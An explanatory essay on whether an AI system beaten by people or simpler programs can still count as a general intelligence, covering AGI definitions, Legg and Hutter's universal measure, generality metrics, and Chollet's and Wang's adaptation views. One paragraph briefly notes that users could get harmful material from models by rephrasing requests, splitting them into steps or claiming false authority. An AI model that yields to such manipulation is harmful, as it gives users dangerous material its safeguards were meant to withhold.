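# Whether an AI System That Is Outwitted by People or Simpler Methods Can Count as a General Intelligence

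## Narrow and general systems, and the argument that a beaten system is not general

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that handles a wide range of tasks at least as well as people do. A narrow system performs well at one task or a small family of tasks. The term AGI dates from 1997, when Mark Gubrud used it in an article about military technologies. The chess computer Deep Blue beat the human world champion the same year. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularized the term among computer scientists a few years later. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell connects the term to Deep Blue's win. She says the term appealed to researchers who thought their field had become absorbed in single tasks such as chess and had lost sight of broadly capable machines.

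Those researchers held that winning at one task did not make a system general. In a newer argument, the argument from defeat, a critic concludes that an AI system is not a general intelligence because people or a much simpler method beat it at a task.

Whether the inference holds matters to AI forecasters because a defeat can decide whether a forecast has come true. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gives a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that a system passes his test only if teams of people with full access to it search for months and find no weak point. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) calls AGI "a constantly moving goalpost", and it will remain one without some agreement on what a weak point proves.

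People already disagree about whether AI systems have reached general intelligence. Two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that existing systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards", according to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. In September, OpenAI's president closed a product briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Fried (2026) in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Others deny that this kind of system is generally intelligent, citing the mistakes it makes.

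### A calculator and an early language model

Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), uses pocket calculators and the first large language models to distinguish how good a system is from how wide a range of tasks it can attempt. Discussions of AGI tend to confuse the two. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, since it does arithmetic faster and more reliably than any person and does nothing else. The first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text) were weak but general. Their prose was clumsy and their answers were unreliable, but they could produce some answer to almost any request a person could type.

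Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, turned the same idea into a grid, with level of performance down the side and narrow or general across the top. AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, sits in the cell for superhuman narrow systems. The ChatGPT of 2023 is an "Emerging AGI", which means that over a wide range of tasks it does as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. (They do not rate the calculator as superhuman. Calculator software goes in a row of its own for things that are not AI at all.)

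The grid is a problem for a simple version of the argument from defeat. An emerging AGI, more or less by definition, loses to skilled people at most of what they are skilled at, but it is still in the general column.

### Game programs and frontier models

AlphaZero is worth a closer look, since programs of its type supply some of the best-known defeats. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of a game and no other knowledge of it. A neural network takes in a board position and puts out two things: a probability for each possible move, **p**, and an estimate *v* of how the game will end. A search procedure then plays out many continuations from that position, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that the search has so far tried seldom. From this the program gets a better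 set of move probabilities, **π**, and picks its move. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends with a result *z*, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the quantity

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term shrinks as the network's forecast of the result improves. The second shrinks as its move probabilities approach those the search found, and the last keeps the parameters from growing too large. The improved network plays the next games, and the process repeats for 700,000 steps. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion program built on decades of human expertise, after four hours of training, and it lost no games in a 100-game match.

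The word "general" in the paper's title describes the training method. Silver and colleagues used that method to train a separate copy of AlphaZero for each of three games (chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi). According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), a network trained for chess cannot play Go well, so the method produced three narrow players. The loser of a match is always a particular trained player, and a critic who draws a conclusion about the training method from that loss is making a further inference.

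A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) defines it as a model that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models. The second condition makes the term relative, so a model can stop being a frontier model without changing if a more capable rival appears. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines the term by capability, with no fixed threshold for a model's size or the computing power used to build it. It includes the agents that developers build on such models, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was a frontier model when it came out in September 2026.

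Developers build these models quite differently from AlphaZero. They start with a very large and varied body of data, much of it text that people wrote, and the basic training task for language models is to predict the next word. Further training follows, and a leading system now costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, thinks word prediction is special, even though it is nominally as specialised a task as playing chess, because doing it well requires grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world. A system that has learned these can then do tasks for which nobody directly trained it, in his view.

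Another difference, especially relevant to contests, is that AlphaZero plays every training game against an opponent, itself, and the rules determine who wins. Predicting the next word involves no opponent or winner, so a frontier model may have been trained this way on a great deal of text about chess, bluffing and fraud without ever having competed against anyone in the process.

The resulting abilities are broad but uneven, and are usually called "jagged". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes systems that answered expert questions in science and wrote working software, yet had trouble counting the objects in a picture or recovering from basic errors in long tasks. Because abilities are this uneven, critics looking for a task on which a system is beaten have usually been able to find one.

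### The argument in four premises

Writers seldom state the argument in full. In February 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reported in *David beats Go-liath* that an amateur had beaten a top Go program in 14 of 15 games, and quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell's comment that "we've been far too hasty to ascribe superhuman levels of intelligence to machines". Russell was questioning the claim that machines were superhuman, since hardly anyone considered a Go program general. The ARC Prize Foundation addresses generality with its test ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games without instructions in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. When the test opened in March 2026, people scored 100% and frontier models 0.26%, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Event* (2026). The foundation then published its records of human play, and in ARC Prize's *Measuring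 Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* it presented them as proof that "we do not yet have AGI".

To get from the score to that conclusion takes four premises:

1. A general intelligence copes with a wide range of tasks, including tasks that change and tasks with opponents.
2. People or a simpler method outwitted or outperformed this system at such a task.
3. The defeat shows that the system lacks an ability. It does not merely reflect a handicap that the test imposed, or a lower level of an ability that the system has.
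4. General intelligences do not lack that ability.

Therefore this system is not a general intelligence.

The conclusion follows from premises 3 and 4 alone, because a system that lacks an ability every general intelligence has is not a general intelligence. Premise 2 is the evidence for premise 3, and premise 1 is the reason to expect that premise 4 is true. A spectacular defeat by itself therefore establishes only premise 2, which is often undisputed.

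People hold Premise 1 in stronger and weaker forms. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told the newsletter Big Technology in early 2025 that an AGI should show "pretty consistent, robust behavior across the board for all cognitive tasks". By that standard, a system that does very badly at even one kind of cognitive task is not an AGI. Morris and colleagues require a given level of performance on *most* cognitive tasks. Their definition of generality includes learning new skills but does not mention opponents, so a system could presumably lose every game of poker it played and still count as general.

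Most of the difficulty lies in premise 3, as ARC-AGI-3 shows. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored low partly because of how the test ran it. The score tripled after two changes of setting, one that let the model keep its earlier reasoning and one that compressed long records. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* records that Astra scored 62.7% in the ARC Prize Foundation's standard harness (the software around a model that gives it inputs, keeps its notes and carries out its actions) and 99.9% in a harness that used OpenAI's own memory features. The 37-point difference could be a handicap that the test imposed. It could also measure something real, if a future AGI ought to manage with the plain notes that the standard harness allows, as the foundation more or less says. The score alone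 does not settle which description is right. Nor does the foundation treat a high score as proof of general intelligence. It still declines to call Astra an AGI because the games are closed and predictable in a way that the world is not.

People are the obvious general intelligences to check premise 4 against, and ARC Prize calls them "our only proof point of general intelligence". The human score of 100% belongs to people taken together. The foundation kept a game in the test if at least two participants beat it, and each participant had a single attempt. In one of the public games, only 2 of 14 players succeeded. Nobody would say that the other 12 lacked general intelligence, so failure at that game cannot be enough to show that a machine lacks it. Failure at nearly all the games might be enough, and the models did fail at nearly all of them in March 2026. The premise requires an ability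 that practically every person has, and a single task will rarely isolate one.

The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural", because different problems call for different abilities and some of these interfere with each other. If she is right, no system or person is generally intelligent, whether or not anyone has beaten them. The argument is therefore of interest only if people count as generally intelligent.

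### Four kinds of defeat

How much a loss tells us depends a good deal on who won, and how.

The simplest case is a loss to a stronger player. Stockfish lost to AlphaZero this way, and the Go champion Lee Sedol lost to the program AlphaGo by four games to one in 2016. No one inferred that Lee lacked some faculty that general intelligences have. The loser had the ability in question, but at a lower level than the winner, so premise 3 fails.

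This is harder to say when a weak player wins with a trick, like the amateur who beat the Go program. The loser is the stronger player overall, so a difference in strength cannot explain the result. Something specific must be wrong with the loser's play, which makes premise 3 a serious possibility. It is still an open question how large the fault is and whether the loser could have corrected it given time.

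In June 2025, ChatGPT lost at chess to Video Chess, a program Atari released in 1979 for a machine running at 1.19 megahertz. Critics called this a comparison of apples and oranges, and they were partly right, since a calculator beats everyone at arithmetic and no one thinks less of people for it. But the winner's simplicity shows how little the task demanded. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT lost badly to Atari's 1979 Video Chess engine*, ChatGPT explained tactics soundly but lost track of captured pieces and mixed up rooks with bishops. The Atari program kept track of the pieces without trouble. The defeat therefore points to a specific weakness, though a better harness might repair it.

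Deception is different again, because the deceiver need not be better at the task, or even take part in it on the same terms. A chess player has to deal with the position on the board, but a person talking to an AI agent can misdescribe the situation, for example by claiming authority they do not have or presenting a forbidden request as harmless. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users could still sometimes get harmful material out of a model by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps. Such a loss may well expose a missing ability, such as telling whom to trust. But people are poor at this too, which casts doubt on premise 4. Morris and colleagues observe that the Turing test, in which a judge has to tell a machine from a person by their written answers, often shows mainly how easy people are to fool.

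## Breadth of tasks and level of ability

Premise 1 is that a general intelligence can handle a wide range of tasks. Losing one contest is almost irrelevant under some proposed ways of measuring that range, but decisive evidence against a system under others.

### Legg and Hutter's universal measure

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence by how well an agent can reach its goals across many different environments. Legg and Hutter wanted the definition to apply to people, dogs, flies and programs alike, so they could not use a list of human tasks. They used chess to show why the range matters. Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it.

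In their set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. For example, the agent might guess how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, keeping both coins if it is right and getting nothing if it is wrong. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. A cleverer agent keeps count of the results and changes its guess if the coins turn out to be biased.

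The intelligence of an agent is then a sum over environments:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, treated as a rule that maps the history so far to the next action. μ is an environment, and the sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose rewards add up to at most 1, so V lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it on some reference machine (an idealised computer that can run any program).

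Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Some unequal weighting is unavoidable because infinitely many environments cannot all have the same share. Legg and Hutter chose this one because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. For example, if a test gives the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected next number is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but it gives 58 next, which no examiner would accept. Because simpler environments have more weight, an agent that expects simple patterns will score better on average.

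In this framework an opponent is part of the environment, so chess against one player is a different environment from chess against another. An agent that loses every game to a given player therefore loses at most 2^(−K) from its score, where K is the length in bits of the program that simulates both the rules and the player. Even if K were only 20, that would be less than a millionth of a point on a scale from 0 to 1, and a program that simulates a human opponent would be enormously longer. Exhaustive search takes a much shorter program than a person does, so a defeat by a simple method can lower an agent's score more than a defeat by a human. This gives some support to critics who find defeats by simple methods more telling, although the reduction is tiny in both cases.

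Legg and Hutter also warn against judging an agent by one outcome. Suppose a stranger lays out twenty $10 notes and points to them one at a time, asking "Yes or no?" A player gets each note only by answering yes. By the thirteenth note an intelligent player has worked this out and says yes, but this time the stranger shoots the player. A dim player who still says no survives by luck, but yes was the better choice given what the player knew.

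A serious flaw in the measure is that K depends on the reference machine, because a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. This hardly matters for a system that only predicts a sequence, because changing the machine alters K by at most a constant and causes a limited number of extra mistakes. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that agents that act have no such guarantee.

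One of their proofs concerns AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed to get the highest possible score on a given machine. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. The proof uses an environment in which any agent that starts with AIXI's first action gets a reward of 0 forever, and any agent that starts differently gets the maximum forever. A computer can simulate this environment, so it already has some small weight. A different reference machine can give this environment a weight of 0.999 and leave 0.001 for all the others combined. The AIXI agent that was the most intelligent on the old machine scores at most 0.001 on the new one, while every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

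A related construction can place any computable agent arbitrarily close to the top of the ranking, even one that does nothing. The dominant environment behaves normally while the agent follows the favoured policy, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. The rigged machine still resembles an ordinary one in at least one respect, since at a tolerance of 0.001, programs for the ordinary machine need only about ten extra bits to run on it.

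Leike and Hutter call such machines unnatural, and nobody would seriously propose measuring intelligence with them. But they know of no principled way to single out a natural machine. One could require the machine to be easy to simulate on some standard machine, but then someone has to choose that standard machine. Depending on the machine, a single lost contest can therefore barely change an agent's score or reduce it to almost nothing. Anyone who uses this measure in an argument from defeat has to defend its weights first.

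Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, reaches a similar conclusion without a reference machine. Majumdar sets limits on computing power and other resources, then judges an agent by its performance on tasks drawn at random from a distribution, which specifies the possible tasks and how often each comes up. On this view, calling a system general makes no sense without naming the distribution. Majumdar also proves that an arbitrarily small change to the distribution can stop a system from qualifying as an AGI.

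Small changes in the probabilities assigned to tasks have little effect on the average score. If performance lies between 0 and 1 and 1% of the probability shifts from some tasks to others, the average moves by at most 0.01, so the verdict flips only if the system was already close to the pass mark. Changing every task slightly while keeping the probabilities the same is more worrying, because a system may do well on each original task and badly on a close variant. An opponent who searches for weaknesses is looking for such variants.

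### Levels and domains taken from people

Most current definitions start from what people can do, which avoids having to weigh every possible environment. Morris and colleagues use percentiles in their grid, which *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarises. A "Competent" system performs as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" reaches the 90th percentile, a "Virtuoso" reaches the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

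On this scale, losing one contest matters mainly at the top. A Virtuoso can lose to the best 1% of skilled people and keep its rating. AlphaGo is rated a Virtuoso among narrow systems, which is consistent with its losing one of five games to Lee Sedol. A system can't be rated Superhuman if even one person regularly beats it. But a general system that drops from Superhuman to Virtuoso is still general. It would become narrow only if it fell short at so many tasks that it could no longer do most of them.

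Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat generality as a matter of degree and replace the two columns with six grades:

| Grade | What the system can do | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| G.0 | No task in any domain | – |
| G.1 | Master one task, such as a single game | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | Master a family of closely related tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Operate successfully in several domains that need different abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
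| G.4 | Operate successfully in most domains of human thought | – |
| G.5 | Carry out all human cognitive tasks | – |

The two language models have the same grade, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from the AI company Anthropic, was clearly more able. It could operate a browser and carry out longer sequences of actions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel record that difference on separate scales for autonomy and for the complexity of the goals a system can pursue.

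A single failure could keep a system out of G.5, which requires it to manage everything, but would rarely matter at lower grades. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet loses at chess, it has one domain fewer out of many and stays at G.3. However, while the two narrow grades require mastery, from G.3 upwards a system only has to operate "successfully", and the scheme defines no threshold for that. The table therefore can't be used to settle a dispute over whether a lost game counts as failure in a domain.

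*A Definition of AGI* defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It scores systems on ten domains worth ten points each, and a system needs all 100 points to count as an AGI. The domains come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities that psychologists derived from about a century of human test results. Many of the tests are adapted from ones that psychologists give to people.

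| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

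In August 2026 the website of *A Definition of AGI* still had no scores for any model later than GPT-5. GPT-5's score of 57 is therefore the newest, but it is a poor guide to what frontier models can do now, because GPT-5 came out about a year before GPT-6 Astra.

None of the ten domains is made up of contests against an opponent. The nearest is on-the-spot reasoning, which gives two points for theory of mind (working out what other people know and believe), one for planning and one for adaptation. The adaptation test is a card-sorting task in which the player must infer the sorting rule from feedback on each attempt. GPT-5 got no credit for it. One point in a hundred is very little for adaptation, particularly if intelligence is defined, as the AI researcher François Chollet defines it, by how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

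Suppose a critic repeatedly beats a system and thereby shows that it has no theory of mind and cannot plan or adapt. If the system had 100 points before, it now has 96. That is still a very high score, but the system is no longer an AGI, because an AGI needs all 100.

The paper acknowledges that the total score can mislead. A system with 90 points but none for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and the paper compares it to an engine whose weakest part limits its power. The paper recommends publishing the whole profile along with the total, and concedes that equal weights are only one of many reasonable choices. It also describes workarounds that hide a weakness, such as using a very large working memory in place of long-term storage. This can work for a while, but it is expensive and fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. OpenAI and the ARC Prize Foundation were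 in effect arguing about such a workaround when they disagreed over which harness to use for ARC-AGI-3.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the simple average because a high score in one domain makes up for a zero in another. One remedy is the generalised mean, calculated by writing each of the ten scores as a fraction *x* between 0 and 1, averaging *x*ᵖ, and raising the result to the power 1/*p*. With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. Lower values of *p* give the weakest domains more influence, and as *p* approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero. GPT-5 gets 57% with *p* = 1 and 49% with *p* = ½. Its geometric mean is 0 because it scored zero for memory storage. A measure that combines these means over a range of values of *p* gives GPT-5 about 24%.

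Of these formulas, the geometric mean is closest to the argument from defeat, since one missing ability reduces the total to zero. But it cannot be right as a measure of general intelligence, because a blind person would score zero for visual processing and therefore zero overall. With the simple average, the same person could score up to 90, which is much more sensible but still below the 100 that an AGI needs. This is a problem for Premise 4. If the list of required abilities is long enough, some obviously intelligent people will lack one of them.

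### Capability and generality as separate quantities

People readily infer a general weakness from one failure. This is often a fair guess about a person, because people who do well on one mental test usually do well on others, as the psychologist Charles Spearman found in the early twentieth century. The guess is riskier with machines. Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman’s Law of Diminishing Returns*, points out that such a correlation depends on the tests and on the group that takes them, so a pattern among people need not appear among programs. Even among people, the correlation varies with ability. Spearman found an average correlation between tests of 0.78 in a group of low ability and 0.47 in a group of normal ability, which suggests that one bad result is weaker evidence of general weakness in an able person than in a less able one.

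Hernández-Orallo gives several reasons why the evenness of a system's results across tasks does not work as a measure of its generality when there is no comparison group. An agent that fails at everything has perfectly even results and would count as completely general. Variance also depends on the scale of the scores, so the scores 6, 6, 4, 6 have four times the variance of 3, 3, 2, 3 although the pattern is identical. And where each result is a pass or a fail, the variance is p(1 − p), with p the share of passes, so two agents with the same success rate get the same figure whichever tasks they failed.

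A later metric gets round this by sorting the tasks by difficulty. The idea behind it is that no agent with limited resources can solve everything, so the fair question is whether it solves all the tasks up to its own limit. Let ψ(h) be the agent's success rate on tasks of difficulty h, a number between 0 and 1. Two integrals over the whole range of difficulty summarise the curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

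M = ∫ h ψ(h) dh

Ψ is the agent's capability, the area under its curve. An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 4 and nothing beyond has a capability of 4. M also adds up the agent's successes but weights each by its difficulty, so M divided by Ψ is the average difficulty of the tasks the agent solves.

Now consider an agent that solves everything up to some limit and nothing above it. Its limit equals its capability Ψ, the average difficulty of the tasks it solves is Ψ/2, and so M = Ψ²/2. No agent with the same capability can have a smaller M, because this one has packed its successes as far towards the easy end as they will go. If an agent fails some easy tasks and makes up for them with harder ones, M rises while Ψ stays the same. The difference between 2M and Ψ² therefore indicates how far the agent is from solving everything up to its limit. Its square root is the spread:

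S = √(2M − Ψ²)

Taking the root puts S in the same units as difficulty. Generality is 1/S, which is infinite when the spread is zero.

Take a scale of difficulty from 0 to 10 and four agents:

| Agent | Solves | Ψ | M | S | Generality (1/S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Everything up to 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 | Infinite |
| B | Everything up to 9 | 9 | 40.5 | 0 | Infinite |
| C | Everything except 8 to 9 | 9 | 41.5 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
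| D | Everything except 2 to 3 | 9 | 47.5 | 3.74 | 0.27 |

Agent D solves everything from 0 to 10 except the tasks between 2 and 3. Solving everything would give M = 10²/2 = 50, and the missing tasks would have contributed (3² − 2²)/2 = 2.5, so agent D has M = 47.5. Then 2M − Ψ² = 95 − 81 = 14, and the square root of 14 is about 3.74.

Agents A and B are equally general, although B is much more capable. When A loses to B on a task of difficulty 6, the loss shows A's limit but has no bearing on its generality. Lee Sedol's loss to AlphaGo is naturally read the same way. Agents B, C and D have the same capability, so a simple average over the scale would not distinguish them. D fails on easy tasks, and its generality is by far the lowest of the four. If the Go program that lost to an amateur failed at something easy, as critics believe, it resembles D.

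An agent that fails one task in ten at random, whatever the difficulty, also has a capability of 9, and its spread is exactly 3. Agent D has a larger spread, so it is less general than this agent. In this example, any gap of width 1 that begins below difficulty 4.5 gives a larger spread than the random mistakes do.

Small gaps also have a disproportionately large effect on the spread because of the square root. If D's gap were a hundredth as wide, so that it failed only between 2 and 2.01, and it solved just enough at the top to keep its capability at 9, its spread would fall to 0.37, a tenth of what it was. A weakness that appears in very few situations can therefore still noticeably lower a system's generality if those situations are easy.

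The metric also makes the argument from defeat more precise. A perfectly general agent that solves a task also solves every easier task, so if two agents are both perfectly general, the more capable one solves everything the other solves. If a less capable agent succeeds where a more capable one fails, at least one of them is not perfectly general, but it may be only the winner. A pocket calculator, for example, beats a mathematician at long division because the calculator is a specialist. To show that the loser is not perfectly general, one has to show that it failed at a task easier than others it can solve. Even that would only show that it falls short of an ideal, since a single failure on an easy task is enough to rule out perfect generality.

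### Who decides what is easy

This measure of generality depends on how difficulty is rated. Suppose someone re-rates the tasks, moving the block that agent D fails from between 2 and 3 to between 8 and 9. D's spread drops from 3.74 to 1.41, though neither the agent nor the tasks have changed. If the block moves to the very top, the spread is zero and D is perfectly general. As long as every result is a clear pass or fail, anyone free to order the tasks can make any agent perfectly general by rating everything it solves as easy and everything it fails as hard. Leike and Hutter used much the same freedom to make an agent that does nothing look intelligent.

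In practice, too, which system is the most general or the most capable can change with the scale used to measure difficulty. In one comparison, 419 programs classified 150 iris flowers into three species by their petal and sepal measurements. On one scale, a flower's difficulty was the number of its ten most similar flowers that belonged to another species. On the other, it was the number of yes-or-no questions a decision tree needed to classify the flower. On the first scale, the most general program was a kind of decision tree and the most capable was a neural network. On the second, the most general was a support vector machine (a method that looks for the widest gap between classes) and the most capable was a simple linear formula.

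Critics of AI systems usually judge a task's difficulty by how many people can do it, so a model's failure to count the objects in a picture seems damning. This measure favours people. If a task's difficulty is the share of people who fail it, the average human success rate must fall steadily as difficulty rises. The average person will therefore look fairly general whatever the tasks are, and premise 4 comes close to being true by definition.

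The alternative is to rate a task by what it takes to solve it, such as the memory, number of steps or length of program required. By that standard, keeping track of the pieces on a chessboard is easy, since a 1979 Atari could do it, and ChatGPT's loss to the Atari program was a failure near the bottom of the scale. But multiplying two twenty-digit numbers is also easy by that standard, and hardly anyone can do it in their head. Majumdar also observes that people routinely fail at large-scale arithmetic that is trivial for machines. People therefore fail at some tasks that this scale rates as easy, so premise 4 may be false.

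The two approaches do not always conflict. In one study, 48 people and 12 programs were asked to complete series of letters. A formula rated the difficulty of each series by the length and running time of the shortest program that could generate it. The formula used no human results, yet people did markedly better on the series it rated as easy, and they were more general than many of the programs. Two programs that relied on arithmetic progressions solved some hard series of that type but missed easy ones of other types, so they had high capability but lower generality than most of the people. Here, the claim that a machine fails at easy tasks does not depend on a scale made to suit people.

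Another such test involved recognising distorted pictures of objects, with difficulty set by the amount of distortion. People and macaque monkeys were right more than 60% of the time at each of the lowest difficulty levels, but none of the six neural networks were. On a different test, made up of simple environments in which the agent learns from rewards, machines were more general than people. And when 496 people tried 23 mazes, with difficulty based on factors such as the size of the maze and the number of steps, about 13% of them did worse on the easier mazes than on the harder ones. They may have followed a strategy that suits only some mazes. Their results are no reason to doubt their general intelligence, or that of a machine that got the same results.

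A critic can avoid most of these difficulties by fixing the scale before the contest and basing it on something other than who won. In games such as chess and Go, an obvious choice is the strength of the opponent. A player who beats everyone weaker and loses to everyone stronger has a spread of zero, and losing to a champion does not count against that player's generality. A player who beats professionals and then loses repeatedly to an amateur has failed at the easy end of a scale that was already in use. However, even this scale assumes that players form a single order of strength, and the amateur's wins are a reason to doubt that.

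## Adaptation to new and changing environments

Most of the definitions in the previous section rate a system by the tasks it can do. On a rival view, a system is general if it can learn to do things nobody built it for. Adaptation here means improving at a task or in an environment through experience of it, after training or design has ended. On this view, a first loss to an unfamiliar opponent is weak evidence against a system's generality, but the evidence becomes serious if the system loses to the same trick ten times.

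### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that skill at chess is evidence of general ability in a person but not in a program. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it using some general ability that could also have been used to learn other things. A program can play well because its developers built in their own knowledge of the game or supplied almost unlimited training data.

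To show how far data alone can go, Chollet describes a program that stores situations along with a good response to each. In a new situation, it uses the response stored for the most similar one. With enough stored situations, it could master any video game, but it would still have no good response to a situation unlike any it had stored. He thought the neural networks of 2019 were much like this. His example was OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, though in a version of the game with 16 characters instead of more than 100. Within days of its release to the public, players who were not champions found strategies that reliably beat it.

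Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks. Of two systems that reach the same skill, the more intelligent one started with less relevant knowledge, needed less practice, or had to go further beyond what it had practised. To make this exact he uses H(s), the length of the shortest program that produces s, which is the same idea as K in Legg and Hutter's measure. H(s | t) is the length of the shortest program that produces s when it has t as an input. Let *Sol* be the shortest program that does a task well enough, *Train* the shortest program that does perfectly on the practice examples, and *Start* the system before any practice. Then:

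Generalisation difficulty = H(Sol | Train) / H(Sol)

Priors = [H(Sol) − H(Sol | Start)] / H(Sol)

Suppose *Sol* is 1,000 bits long. If it takes another 300 bits to get from *Train* to *Sol*, the generalisation difficulty is 0.3. If it takes 400 bits to get there from *Start*, the system began with 60% of the solution, so its priors are 0.6. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives at each step of practice, added up and divided by H(Sol). If a fast learner has absorbed everything useful after ten steps, another ninety add nothing to its experience, whereas all hundred count against a slow learner that needs them.

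A small example shows where generalisation difficulty comes from. A program has to label numbers true or false, and its training examples are −0.75, which is false, and 0.15, which is true. The shortest rule that fits both is "true if above zero", but it fails on the next number, −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stores both training examples and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Handling unexpected cases takes a longer program, so the simplest rule that fits the training examples is not always the best one for new cases.

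Nobody can compute H in general, so the definition is mainly a guide to designing tests. A fair test gives people and machines tasks that rely on the same basic knowledge and that are new to both the system and its developers. If the developers foresaw a task, the system may only appear to cope with something new.

Chollet distinguishes several levels of generalisation. A program that plays noughts and crosses by listing every position does not generalise at all, because it never meets a position it hasn't listed. A program that tells cats from dogs in new pictures generalises locally, to new cases of a task it was trained on. Broad generalisation means handling unforeseen situations across a family of related tasks, and a robot that could make coffee in any kitchen would show it. Extreme generalisation extends to entirely new tasks in unfamiliar domains, and Chollet reserves the word "generality"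 for extreme generalisation over the range of tasks that people deal with. In 2019, before ChatGPT was released, he thought that arguably no AI system had reached even the broad level.

### Too little knowledge and too little time

Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, puts less weight on results. He defines intelligence as the ability of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment with "insufficient knowledge and resources". Such a system has limited speed and memory. It works in real time, so new tasks can arrive at any moment and a correct answer may come too late to be useful. It is also open, meaning nobody restricts what others may tell it or ask it to do.

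In Wang's definition, a system adapts when it uses past experience to predict the future and changes its behaviour accordingly, even if the prediction is wrong and the change makes things worse. For Wang, the opposite of intelligence is "having a constant and invariant ability", like an animal's instinct or an ordinary computer program. A critic who accepts this definition has to show that the system did not revise its play in response to a lost game, because the loss alone is weak evidence against its intelligence.

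Crosby and Shevlin (2020) replied that success at tasks should count for somewhat more, as it does when people call an animal or a human expert intelligent. They have a point, since under Wang's definition a system could keep revising its play sensibly, lose every game, and still be intelligent. Xu (2024), in *What is Meant by AGI?*, stays close to Wang, defining general intelligence as adaptation to open environments with limited resources, according to certain principles, and leaving the disputed matters to those principles. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) calls Wang's definition one of the closest to a consensus.

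Wang also argues that intelligence has an advantage only in environments that change, but not too fast or too radically. In a static environment, a fixed program is usually simpler and more efficient, and in a completely unpredictable one, neither a fixed program nor an intelligent system does well. The rules of chess do not change, so ChatGPT's loss to a 1979 Atari program is roughly what one would expect from Wang's account, and it reflects the nature of chess more than ChatGPT's ability to adapt.

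### Whether anything is general

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, also put adaptation first, but want to drop the word "general". One of them, the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, had already called general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast. They propose a different goal, superhuman adaptable intelligence, which means a system that can adapt to outperform people at any task people can do, and to handle useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure it by how fast it learns new tasks.

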